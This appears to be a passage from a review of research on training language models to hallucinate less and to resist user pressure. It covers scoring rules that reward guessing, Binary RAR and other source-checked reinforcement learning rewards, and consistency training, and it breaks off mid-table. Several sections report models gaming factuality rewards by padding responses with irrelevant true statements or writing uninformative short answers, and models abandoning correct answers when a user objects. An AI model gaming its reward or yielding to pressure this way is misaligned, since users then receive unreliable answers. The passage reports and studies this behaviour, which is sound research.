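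| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's chatbot | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DPO, checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |

Checking claims against Wikipedia gave more correct facts and fewer wrong ones than ordinary fine-tuning. Scoring claims by the model's confidence also reduced errors but gave slightly fewer correct facts. With the older Llama 1, correct facts fell further, from 13.8 to 10.6 per biography. It is notable that confidence scoring worked this well, since a claim the model repeats confidently may still be false.

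FActScore was used both to choose the preferred responses and to measure the improvement, an arrangement that had exaggerated the success of control codes and FaithDial. This time, human checks gave broadly similar results. For Llama 1, human estimates of the share of correct facts rose from 58 to 85 per cent in biographies and from 66 to 84 per cent in medical answers. The gain measured by FActScore was similar for biographies but larger for medical answers, at 27 points compared with 18 in the human estimates.

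GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-trained version of Llama 1 less conversational than the ordinary one in 31 of 40 comparisons. Some biographies also listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

*FLAME* (2024) applies similar ideas to general instruction-following, first in fine-tuning and then in DPO. One of its experiments, described by Gekhman and colleagues, compared fine-tuning on responses the original model wrote from memory with fine-tuning on responses written using retrieved documents. Retrieval should make responses more accurate, but the model trained on the retrieval-based ones became less factual, probably because they contained facts it did not know.

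Not every instruction asks for facts, so FLAME uses a classifier to identify those that do and applies its factual training only to them. Applying it to every instruction made the responses less helpful. After both stages of training, an automatic judge preferred the model's responses to those of a baseline 46.8 per cent of the time without the classifier and 51.7 per cent with it. But the model trained with the classifier made more mistakes in biographies, averaging 23.7 correct and 30.3 wrong facts in each, compared with 21.7 and 25.3 without it.

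### Why grading can make guessing worthwhile

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) seeks to explain why chatbots still guess despite these methods. It argues that next-word prediction produces false statements and that the usual way of grading models then discourages developers from removing them.

The argument about next-word prediction applies even if the training text contains no mistakes. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. Kalai and colleagues show that any language model can also serve as a classifier that separates valid statements from errors, and they prove that

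$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misclassifies when half are valid and half are false ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. $\delta$ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, which next-word training tends to keep small.

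Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small. If the training text never mentions the date, the classifier can do little better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is close to one half and the formula gives an error rate close to 1. Kalai and colleagues also prove a general result for facts of this kind. For example, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should answer at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions falsely.

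This result applies to a model before fine-tuning, and later training could teach it to abstain. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could score "I don't know" lower than an answer containing false statements.

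They propose telling the model how much confidence it needs before answering. If the threshold is $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $L = t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for answering, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. At a confidence of 0.6, answering is worth $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so the model should abstain. At 0.9, it is worth $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$, so it should answer. Other thresholds give:

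| Confidence $p$ | $t = 0$, no penalty | $t = 0.5$, penalty 1 | $t = 0.75$, penalty 3 | $t = 0.9$, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Which of the two versions of PaLM 2-S with different labels for unknown facts scores higher depends on whether wrong answers lose points. On accuracy alone, the version that always answered scores 43.0 points per 100 questions, and the version trained to abstain scores 36.3. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the version that always answered scores −14.0 and the version trained to abstain scores 13.9.

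Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found the same conflict when comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, but deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

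When instructed to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question. Its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points, while its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9. If its other answers stayed about the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

### Objections to the scoring argument

OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, that better models won't eliminate hallucinations by always being right, because some questions have no findable answer, however capable the model. Searching the web helps, but Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy-based grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

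Others hold that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and his co-author Santosh Vempala had themselves published a proof titled *Calibrated language models must hallucinate*. OpenAI replies that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. The two positions are compatible because the proof concerns models whose probabilities match their training text, and later training can change those probabilities.

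Another objection is that penalties for wrong answers are not new. Some school exams have long used them, and tests for hallucination already exist. Kalai and colleagues agree, but they argue that a few specialized tests have little influence while the best-known ones reward guessing. They want the main tests to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question.

The 2026 paper includes an experiment on this proposal. Four models answered SimpleQA with and without a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it:

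| Model | Accuracy only | Penalty of 1, not stated to the model | Penalty of 1, stated to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When scoring included a penalty, the check raised every model's score, whether or not the model knew about the penalty. This suggests that the penalty itself rewards caution. Telling models about the penalty has a separate benefit, because they adjust how often they abstain. Without the check, all four models scored higher when they knew about the penalty.

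Stating the rule did not make the models good at predicting whether their answers were correct. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be. The harm a mistake does also varies. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Their three categories of correct, wrong and "I don't know" leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess", which may be more useful than a refusal.

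The evidence that grading causes chatbots to guess is still indirect. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The later experiment shows that a scoring rule can change which system looks better, but it didn't include training a model under the new rule. Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment provides more direct evidence, because changing only the reward for abstaining changed whether the model guessed.

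## Rewarding responses that survive a check against sources, 2025–2026

A model trained by reinforcement learning will guess if guessing scores better than abstaining. This became a larger problem when developers began using reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The usual reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, because a program can check that easily in mathematics and coding. This reward made models much better at hard problems, but it gives no credit for abstaining and does not penalize errors in the working.

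*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. Search results supported 44.7 per cent of the claims in long answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and 55.0 per cent of those from DeepSeek-V3. The figures were 38.3 per cent for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 51.4 per cent for Qwen 2.5. Unlike these comparisons, two controlled experiments can isolate the effect of the reward.

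*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports the results of training four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 per cent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training, and 8 per cent after training with a reward for correct answers alone. One problem gives the average of a run of consecutive whole numbers after one has been erased, and asks which number is missing. It can't be answered without knowing where the numbers start, but a model trained this way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

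Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The same model now declined 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90 to 85 per cent. It also declined 99 per cent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. But all the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so a model that refused every non-mathematical question would have scored just as well.

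The other experiment, in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026), measured support instead of refusals. Small reasoning models answered questions about a passage they were given. After training with a reward for correct answers alone, Qwen3-1.7B was about as accurate as before, but the share of its answers that the passage supported fell from 90.1 to 81.8 per cent. A smaller DeepSeek model's answers became better supported, but its reasoning became less supported. A misreading of the passage that happens to lead to the right answer earns the full reward, so training makes it more likely to recur.

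### How Binary RAR works

One remedy is to check whole responses against documents during training. In October 2025, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, introduced a simple version called binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. They applied it to two of Alibaba's reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, which have about 8 and 4 billion parameters. It works as follows:

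1. **Prompts.** The researchers took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and OpenAI's models. They used GPT-4.1 to select those whose replies contain checkable facts.
2. **Documents.** For each prompt, they searched Google using the reply already in the dataset, and saved up to ten web pages. They dropped prompts with fewer than three pages. Saving the pages beforehand avoids a web search for every response during training.
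3. **Responses.** The model in training writes eight responses to each prompt.
4. **Verification.** A word-matching search picks the eight most relevant extracts from the saved pages for each response. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, acts as the verifier. It reads the prompt, the response and the extracts, and looks for contradictions.
5. **Reward.** A response with no contradictions earns 1. A response with any contradiction earns 0.

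Training aims to raise the average reward without moving the model too far from its original behaviour:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the original model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

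The method for updating the model, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response with the others to the same prompt. If $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th response, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on the size of each step.

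Suppose two of the eight responses pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.43$. The two that pass have an advantage of $0.75/0.43\approx1.73$, and the six that fail have $-0.25/0.43\approx-0.58$. If seven pass, each has an advantage of only 0.38, and the one that fails has −2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, they all get the same reward, so none has an advantage over the others.

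The reward gives no partial credit, so a response with 19 true claims and one that the extracts contradict earns 0, the same as one that is wrong throughout. Shorter responses are therefore more likely to pass. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of passing, a response with 20 claims has a 36 per cent chance and one with five has a 77 per cent chance.

"I don't know" contains nothing to contradict, so it always earns 1, while an answer with probability $p$ of passing earns $p$ on average. A model trying only to maximize this reward should therefore abstain unless it is certain its answer will pass. This is a stricter rule than any of the penalties in the scoring argument for abstention would imply.

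The drift penalty keeps the model from abstaining on every question. The original models seldom abstain, so a model that always abstained would be far from its starting point. Chen, Asai and colleagues explain that the model can gain the most reward for the least change by keeping the answers it is confident about and abstaining on the rest. In one comparison, a model trained with $\beta$ set to 0.001 got its reward by writing very short, uninformative responses, and a value of 0.003 prevented this. They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10 per cent.

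### What Binary RAR changed

The tests use two kinds of hallucination rate. For biographies and for WildHallucinations, which asks about many rare people, places and things, it is the share of claims that retrieved passages do not support. For PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it is the share of questions that the model answers wrongly. In AlpacaEval, an automatic judge compares responses to general requests, and a higher score is better. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

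| Further training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning on its most factual responses | 75.3% | 46.5% | 70.4% | 50.0% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward from a judge of general quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
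| Reward for the share of supported claims | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR had the lowest hallucination rate on all four tests and kept the model's general abilities roughly the same. Rewarding general quality made the long responses less accurate. Different models checked the responses in training and in the tests, which weakens the objection that the same judge both guided the training and graded the results, but all the judges were automatic.

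The comparison with the claim-by-claim reward is closer than it looks. On WildHallucinations, the two methods are only 0.3 points apart, and the claim-by-claim version was trained for half as many steps because further training would have damaged its general abilities. As Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it, this version also lacked the relevance term used in the reward that inspired it, by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

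On short questions, nearly all the improvement came from abstaining. The paper's summary reports 44.4 and 21.7 per cent fewer incorrect answers on PopQA and GPQA, but these are percentage points, and the relative reductions are 62 and 43 per cent. For every 100 questions, the published rates work out as:

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Original | 20.4 | 71.2 | 8.4 |
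| PopQA | Binary RAR | 18.0 | 26.8 | 55.2 |
| GPQA | Original | 48.8 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| GPQA | Binary RAR | 44.2 | 28.3 | 27.5 |

On PopQA, the model gave up about two correct answers to avoid 44 wrong ones. The trade-off was less favourable on GPQA, where it gave up about five correct answers to avoid 22 wrong ones. When the researchers told the model to answer every question, it was slightly more accurate on both tests than before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

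Long responses changed in a similar way. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mostly stopped writing claims it was likely to get wrong. Even so, passages did not support 45.8 per cent of the claims in its biographies.

### Contradiction and support

Chen, Asai and colleagues define a correct response as one whose information is all supported by the evidence, but they instruct their verifier to give a reward of 1 even when a response includes information absent from the documents, as long as the documents don't contradict it. A claim that no retrieved extract mentions therefore passes, whether it is true or invented.

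"I absolutely love to surf" would pass Binary RAR's check, since no web page contradicts it. LaMDA's draft claim that Rosalie Gascoigne inspired Miró would also have passed if checked against the search results LaMDA found, because they didn't mention Miró. LaMDA dropped the claim because it lacked support, but Binary RAR would have given the model no reason to drop it.

There is a good argument for the weaker test, which checks only for contradiction. Ten saved pages can't cover every true claim a response might make, so a reward that required support would penalise a correct claim whenever the search missed its source. If none of the extracts are relevant, the contradiction test passes every response, and the group update then favours none of them. A support test would fail them all or, worse, pass whichever response makes the fewest claims.

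The drawback is that the reward is weakest where there is little evidence, which is probably also where models invent the most. The choice of pages may make this worse. The researchers searched for pages matching one existing reply, so those pages are less likely to contradict a new response that moves to another subject.

Training Qwen3-8B against contradictions reduced its unsupported claims. In tests on long responses, which measured whether sources supported the claims, the rate of unsupported claims fell by 18 to 30 points. A model that leaves out doubtful claims omits some that the sources contradict and some that they never mention. The published rates combine both kinds, so it is unclear whether claims that no source mentions became rarer.

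### Claim-by-claim rewards and how models game them

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a continuous reward, which can take many values instead of two. If VeriScore counts $T$ checkable claims in a response and finds support for $F$ of them in search results, the reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's response}].$$

The first term is close to the share of claims with support. Adding 1 to $T$ lowers the score of very short responses the most, since one supported claim out of one scores 0.5 and 50 out of 50 scores 0.98. The second term rewards detail. The last term is $\mu$ if a judge prefers the response to one from the original model, and zero otherwise.

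They needed the last term because of responses like one to the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model wrote that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A reward for support and detail scores this highly. Testing different combinations of the terms on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, gave these averages over six sets of questions:

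| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per response | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Support | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

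The model with the highest share of supported claims wrote the responses that the judge rated lowest. They were full of true general statements that had little to do with the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version rewarded for support and comparison, but not detail, as their main model, and their headline results come from that version.

Preference training on the same kind of data raised the share of supported claims almost as much as reinforcement learning did, to 67.8 per cent, but the judge preferred the preference-trained model's responses to the original model's only 37.8 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning's advantage here was therefore mostly in the quality of the responses.

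Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check these results, partly because of the cost, which they put at about $4 per response. They used a fast version of VeriScore to compute the reward and the original version to run the test. Both versions use the same method and probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain may be smaller than it appears.

Chen, Asai and colleagues found other ways a model can game a reward for factual accuracy. When they rewarded the share of claims that documents did not contradict, the model wrote true but less relevant statements. When they had the verifier rate responses from 0 to 10, the model drifted towards styles the verifier scored highly. Converting the share of supported claims into a pass or fail, with a threshold of 0.5, still lowered the quality of responses. A two-valued reward is therefore not enough. It also seems to matter that Binary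 RAR judges the response as a whole, so extra true statements can't make up for a false one.

Speed also shapes these designs, because training requires checking thousands of responses. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the checks in parallel on 32 specialised chips. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training. It scores claims with a checklist and a truthfulness model, both prepared in advance and based on verified knowledge that the original model can already express. This takes less computation, but it no longer compares responses with retrieved documents.

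### Checking the working as well as the answer

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) check the facts in a reasoning model's working. GPT-4o-mini splits the working into separate facts and looks for support for each in a knowledge base. The share of facts with support, between 0 and 1, becomes part of the reward. A correct final answer adds 2 points, a refusal adds 1, and a wrong answer subtracts 1. Following the required format adds another point.

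Excluding the points for facts and format, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ points on average. Refusing earns 1 point, so the reward encourages a model to refuse whenever its confidence is below two-thirds.

The results seem to fit this arithmetic. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 78.0 per cent wrongly before KnowRL training and 57.7 per cent after. Refusals rose from 20.3 to 40.7 per cent, while correct answers stayed at about 1.7 per cent. TruthRL, which encourages abstention by scoring only the final response, reduced wrong answers to 61.0 per cent on the same model. It did slightly better than KnowRL on the other model that Ren and colleagues tested. Checking the facts in the model's reasoning may therefore have added little to the effect of rewarding refusals.

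Two different methods from 2026 are both called FaithRL. Both give the model questions with documents to reason from. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) use questions that require combining facts from several documents. For some questions, they remove a document needed for the answer, which makes "I don't know" the correct response.

Their reward depends on how good the model was to begin with. If the original model answers a share $x_0$ of questions correctly and a share $y_0$ wrongly, a correct response earns $y_0$, a needless refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $x_0$. On an answerable question, answering beats refusing only if the model's chance of being right is above

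$$\frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0}.$$

On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 started with 54.1 per cent correct and 32.8 per cent wrong, which gives a threshold of 62 per cent. Qwen 2.5 started with 59.2 per cent correct and 16.3 per cent wrong, which gives a threshold of 78 per cent. A model that already makes few mistakes therefore needs higher confidence before it answers.

A verifier also checks whether each step of the reasoning uses only the evidence that the question requires. Training then reinforces only the supported steps in responses with above-average rewards and discourages only the unsupported steps in responses with below-average rewards. This avoids reinforcing a lucky guess that reaches the right answer or discouraging sound early steps in a failed attempt.

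With Llama 3.1, the method averaged 9.8 per cent wrong answers over three sets of questions, compared with 16.1 per cent for GRPO with a reward for correct answers alone. Correct responses rose from 80.7 to 84.3 per cent. In tests of the separate parts on Qwen 2.5, much of the drop in wrong answers came from the scoring rule. The rule alone cut wrong answers from 14.4 to 8.8 per cent but also lowered correct responses from 82.8 to 79.8 per cent. Adding the step check cut wrong answers further, to 7.3 per cent, and recovered most of the lost correct responses. The method needs training questions with the required evidence already marked, and few real conversations have this marking.

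Nie, Deng and colleagues designed their FaithRL for small reasoning models. A detector checks each sentence of the model's reasoning against the passage. At the first unsupported sentence, the system cuts off the reasoning and has the model try again from the last supported point. Training then compares the original and new versions, which are identical up to the error. When the final answer is correct, each supported sentence also adds 1 to the reward and each unsupported sentence subtracts 1.

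The models also exploited this by writing sentences that repeated the passage accurately but got no closer to an answer. Nie, Deng and colleagues added a penalty for sentences that closely resemble earlier ones. The full method raised the share of answers that the passage supported from 66.2 to 79.8 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Without the second attempt at the working, the share was only 67.2 per cent, so the rewards for individual sentences achieved little by themselves.

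*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) had already combined a reward for correct answers with a check on whether evidence entails each sentence of the model's reasoning. In Gui and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2.5 gave wrong answers 18.3 per cent of the time after training with this method and 20.1 per cent with KnowRL, compared with 16.2 per cent without either. The same reward can lower errors for one model and kind of question and raise them for another.

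### Counting accuracy only when the citations hold

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, make support a condition for any credit. Their system answers medical exam questions. It searches clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts, then writes a list of claims with numbered citations, followed by its answer. A separate model estimates the probability that each claim's cited text entails it. If this exceeds 0.7 for every claim, the support score $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average of the probabilities. If even one claim falls short, or has no citation, the score is −0.5. The main part of the reward is

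$$r_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}}>0]+0.5\,r_{\text{faith}},$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Smaller terms reward relevant searches and discourage excessive searching, which could otherwise help the model collect so many citations that one of them happens to fit.

Suppose the answer is correct and the four claims have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40. Their average is 0.81, but the last claim fails, so the response gets no reward for correctness and its total is −0.25. If all four probabilities were 0.90, the total would be 1.45. A wrong answer with the same four probabilities of 0.90 would score 0.45, which is more than the correct answer with one bad citation.

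The experiment compared versions of one model with 7 billion parameters. A claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or if its citations do not entail it:

| Training | Correct answers | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Reward for support, but not as a condition | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Correct answers count only with support | 75.1% | 4.7% |

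Rewarding the model only for correct answers made it more accurate but nearly doubled its fabricated claims, probably because it answered from memory and attached citations afterwards. When the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text, this version's accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for the full method. Chen, Zhang and Cai illustrate the danger with a system that recommends the right heart drug but says the drug cuts events by 38 per cent, when the cited trial found 14 per cent.

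On exam questions, at least, improving support did not reduce accuracy. GPT-5.5 judged the fabricated claims, and its verdicts agreed well with physicians' verdicts. The test requires the cited text to entail the claim, so a claim that the text never mentions fails, though it would pass under Binary RAR. But the method depends on questions with known answers, and even when a citation entails a claim, the response can leave out an important caveat from the same source.

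### From single questions to conversations

All the hallucination rates above come from responses to single prompts, so using them to predict a chatbot's behavior over a long conversation is an extrapolation. Nie, Deng and colleagues state that their results are not enough to establish that the method works in dialogue. The prompts for Binary RAR came from real chats, which makes them more realistic than exam questions, but the researchers still trained and tested the model one response at a time.

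Some researchers have used reinforcement learning on whole conversations, but with rewards that don't check statements against a source. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model scores each turn for consistency with an assigned persona or with earlier lines. Like the contradiction penalties of 2018 to 2020, this could reward a chatbot for repeating an invented biography. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), the chatbot receives a problem piece by piece over several turns. It earns a reward for a correct final answer, or for abstaining if some pieces are withheld.

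In *GTA-RAG* (2026), "multi-turn" refers to rounds of searching to answer one question, not turns in a conversation. In the first stage of training, a correct answer gets a larger reward if the system has retrieved the complete chain of evidence, but the second stage rewards the answer alone.

Results from single prompts might not carry over to conversations. A verifier without the earlier turns can't check a reply such as "he was 25 years old". Pages saved for one prompt may be useless once the subject changes. An unsupported claim that passes the check also becomes part of the model's input for its next reply. But a model that has learned to leave out doubtful claims in general could well keep doing so in conversation. Testing this would require scoring every turn against evidence retrieved for that turn and measuring whether unsupported claims become more common as the conversation goes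 on.

At least one developer has described using a reward of this kind in a model it has released. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) presents a publicly downloadable medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. During training, one model splits each response into claims, and another searches medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain. To save time, the system stores these labels and reuses them for claims with the same or nearly the same meaning. This cut searches by about 85 per cent, but the system can treat claims that give slightly different drug doses as equivalent, so the developers added a step to filter out such errors.

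Baichuan trained separate models for different skills and then merged them into one. It used the fact-checking reward to train health advice. To train diagnosis over several turns, it used simulated patients and gave separate rewards for asking questions, ordering tests and reaching a diagnosis. The merged model does both jobs, but Baichuan trained fact-checking and long consultations separately.

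## Training answers to stay the same under user pressure, 2024–2026

The source-checked rewards of 2025 and 2026 score one response at a time, but in a conversation the user can object to what the chatbot has written. In an example from *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a user asks what Brendan Canty does for a living, and the chatbot correctly answers that he is a musician. The user offers no evidence against this and only replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", but the chatbot then wrongly says that Canty is a poet.

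Researchers call changing an answer under user pressure sycophancy, a broad term that also covers flattery. Often the user asserts a falsehood, such as "I think he's a poet", and the chatbot adopts it. The chatbot contradicts itself, as the persona chatbots of 2018 did, but here it does so because the user objected.

A chatbot is sometimes right to change its answer. In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, a model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of Violin Concerto No. 1. The user supplies a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto of that name, and the model changes its answer to Bruch. Training should teach a chatbot to keep its answer when a user objects without evidence, while still allowing corrections like this one.

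### Training on the answer to a clean prompt

Consistency training uses the model's own answer to a neutral question as the target. Let $x$ be the question by itself (the clean prompt) and $x'$ the same question with a misleading addition, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The original model answers $x$, and this answer, $y$, becomes the training example for $x'$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x').$$

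This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the prompt and the answer come from different versions of the question. It needs no answer key, because the model only has to respond as it would have without the addition.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They were concerned about the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. When asked about oil spills and plants, GPT-3.5 wrote that spills usually make nutrients less available. When the prompt hinted at a different option, it wrote that oil breaks down and adds nutrients, and it did not mention the hint.

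They trained on 10,000 examples in which the user suggested an answer, half of them with written reasoning, and added the same number of general instructions to preserve the model's other skills. They chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes right. A control model trained on its own answers to clean prompts, to show how much of any change came from extra fine-tuning alone. The tests used different question sets and always pushed towards a wrong answer:

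| Misleading feature | Original model | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Average of eight features not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

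Most rows show how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed towards it. The "Are you sure?" row shows the share of initially correct answers that the model changed. That share fell by 33 points even though the training never included the question. The control accounts for 11 of those points.

Of the features in the table, the method worked least well against an argument for a wrong answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies faulty steps from the argument, whereas most of the other features only draw it towards a particular option. This weakness limits the method's use in conversation, since people who believe something false can often give a reason for it.

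Accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9 to 61.5 per cent, but the control's fell to 61.1, so the loss probably came from fine-tuning in general. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 per cent. The model also remained as inconsistent as the control when the researchers reworded a question without adding a hint.

### Matching words or internal activations

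Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that works inside the model. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations. Activation consistency training makes the activations for the misleading prompt resemble those for the clean one:

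$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \underset{t,\,l}{\text{average}}\ \bigl\lVert h_{t,l}(x') - h^{0}_{t,l}(x) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

Here $h_{t,l}$ is the list of activations at token $t$ and layer $l$ in the model being trained, and $h^0_{t,l}$ is the corresponding list in the original model. The average covers only the text that both prompts end with, because training on every token was unstable. The loss uses only the prompts, so the model never trains on an answer.

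Before any training, the researchers tested the idea by copying the clean prompt's activations into the model while it read the misleading prompt. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, then avoided the user's wrong answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent without the copied activations.

They then trained four Gemma models and Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash (with its step-by-step reasoning turned off) on prompts in which the user preferred a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU exam questions with a wrong suggestion added. The table shows the share of questions on which each model avoided that suggestion. The last column shows the results of preference training (DPO), which favoured the model's answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the misleading one.

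| Model | Original | Matching words | Matching activations | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
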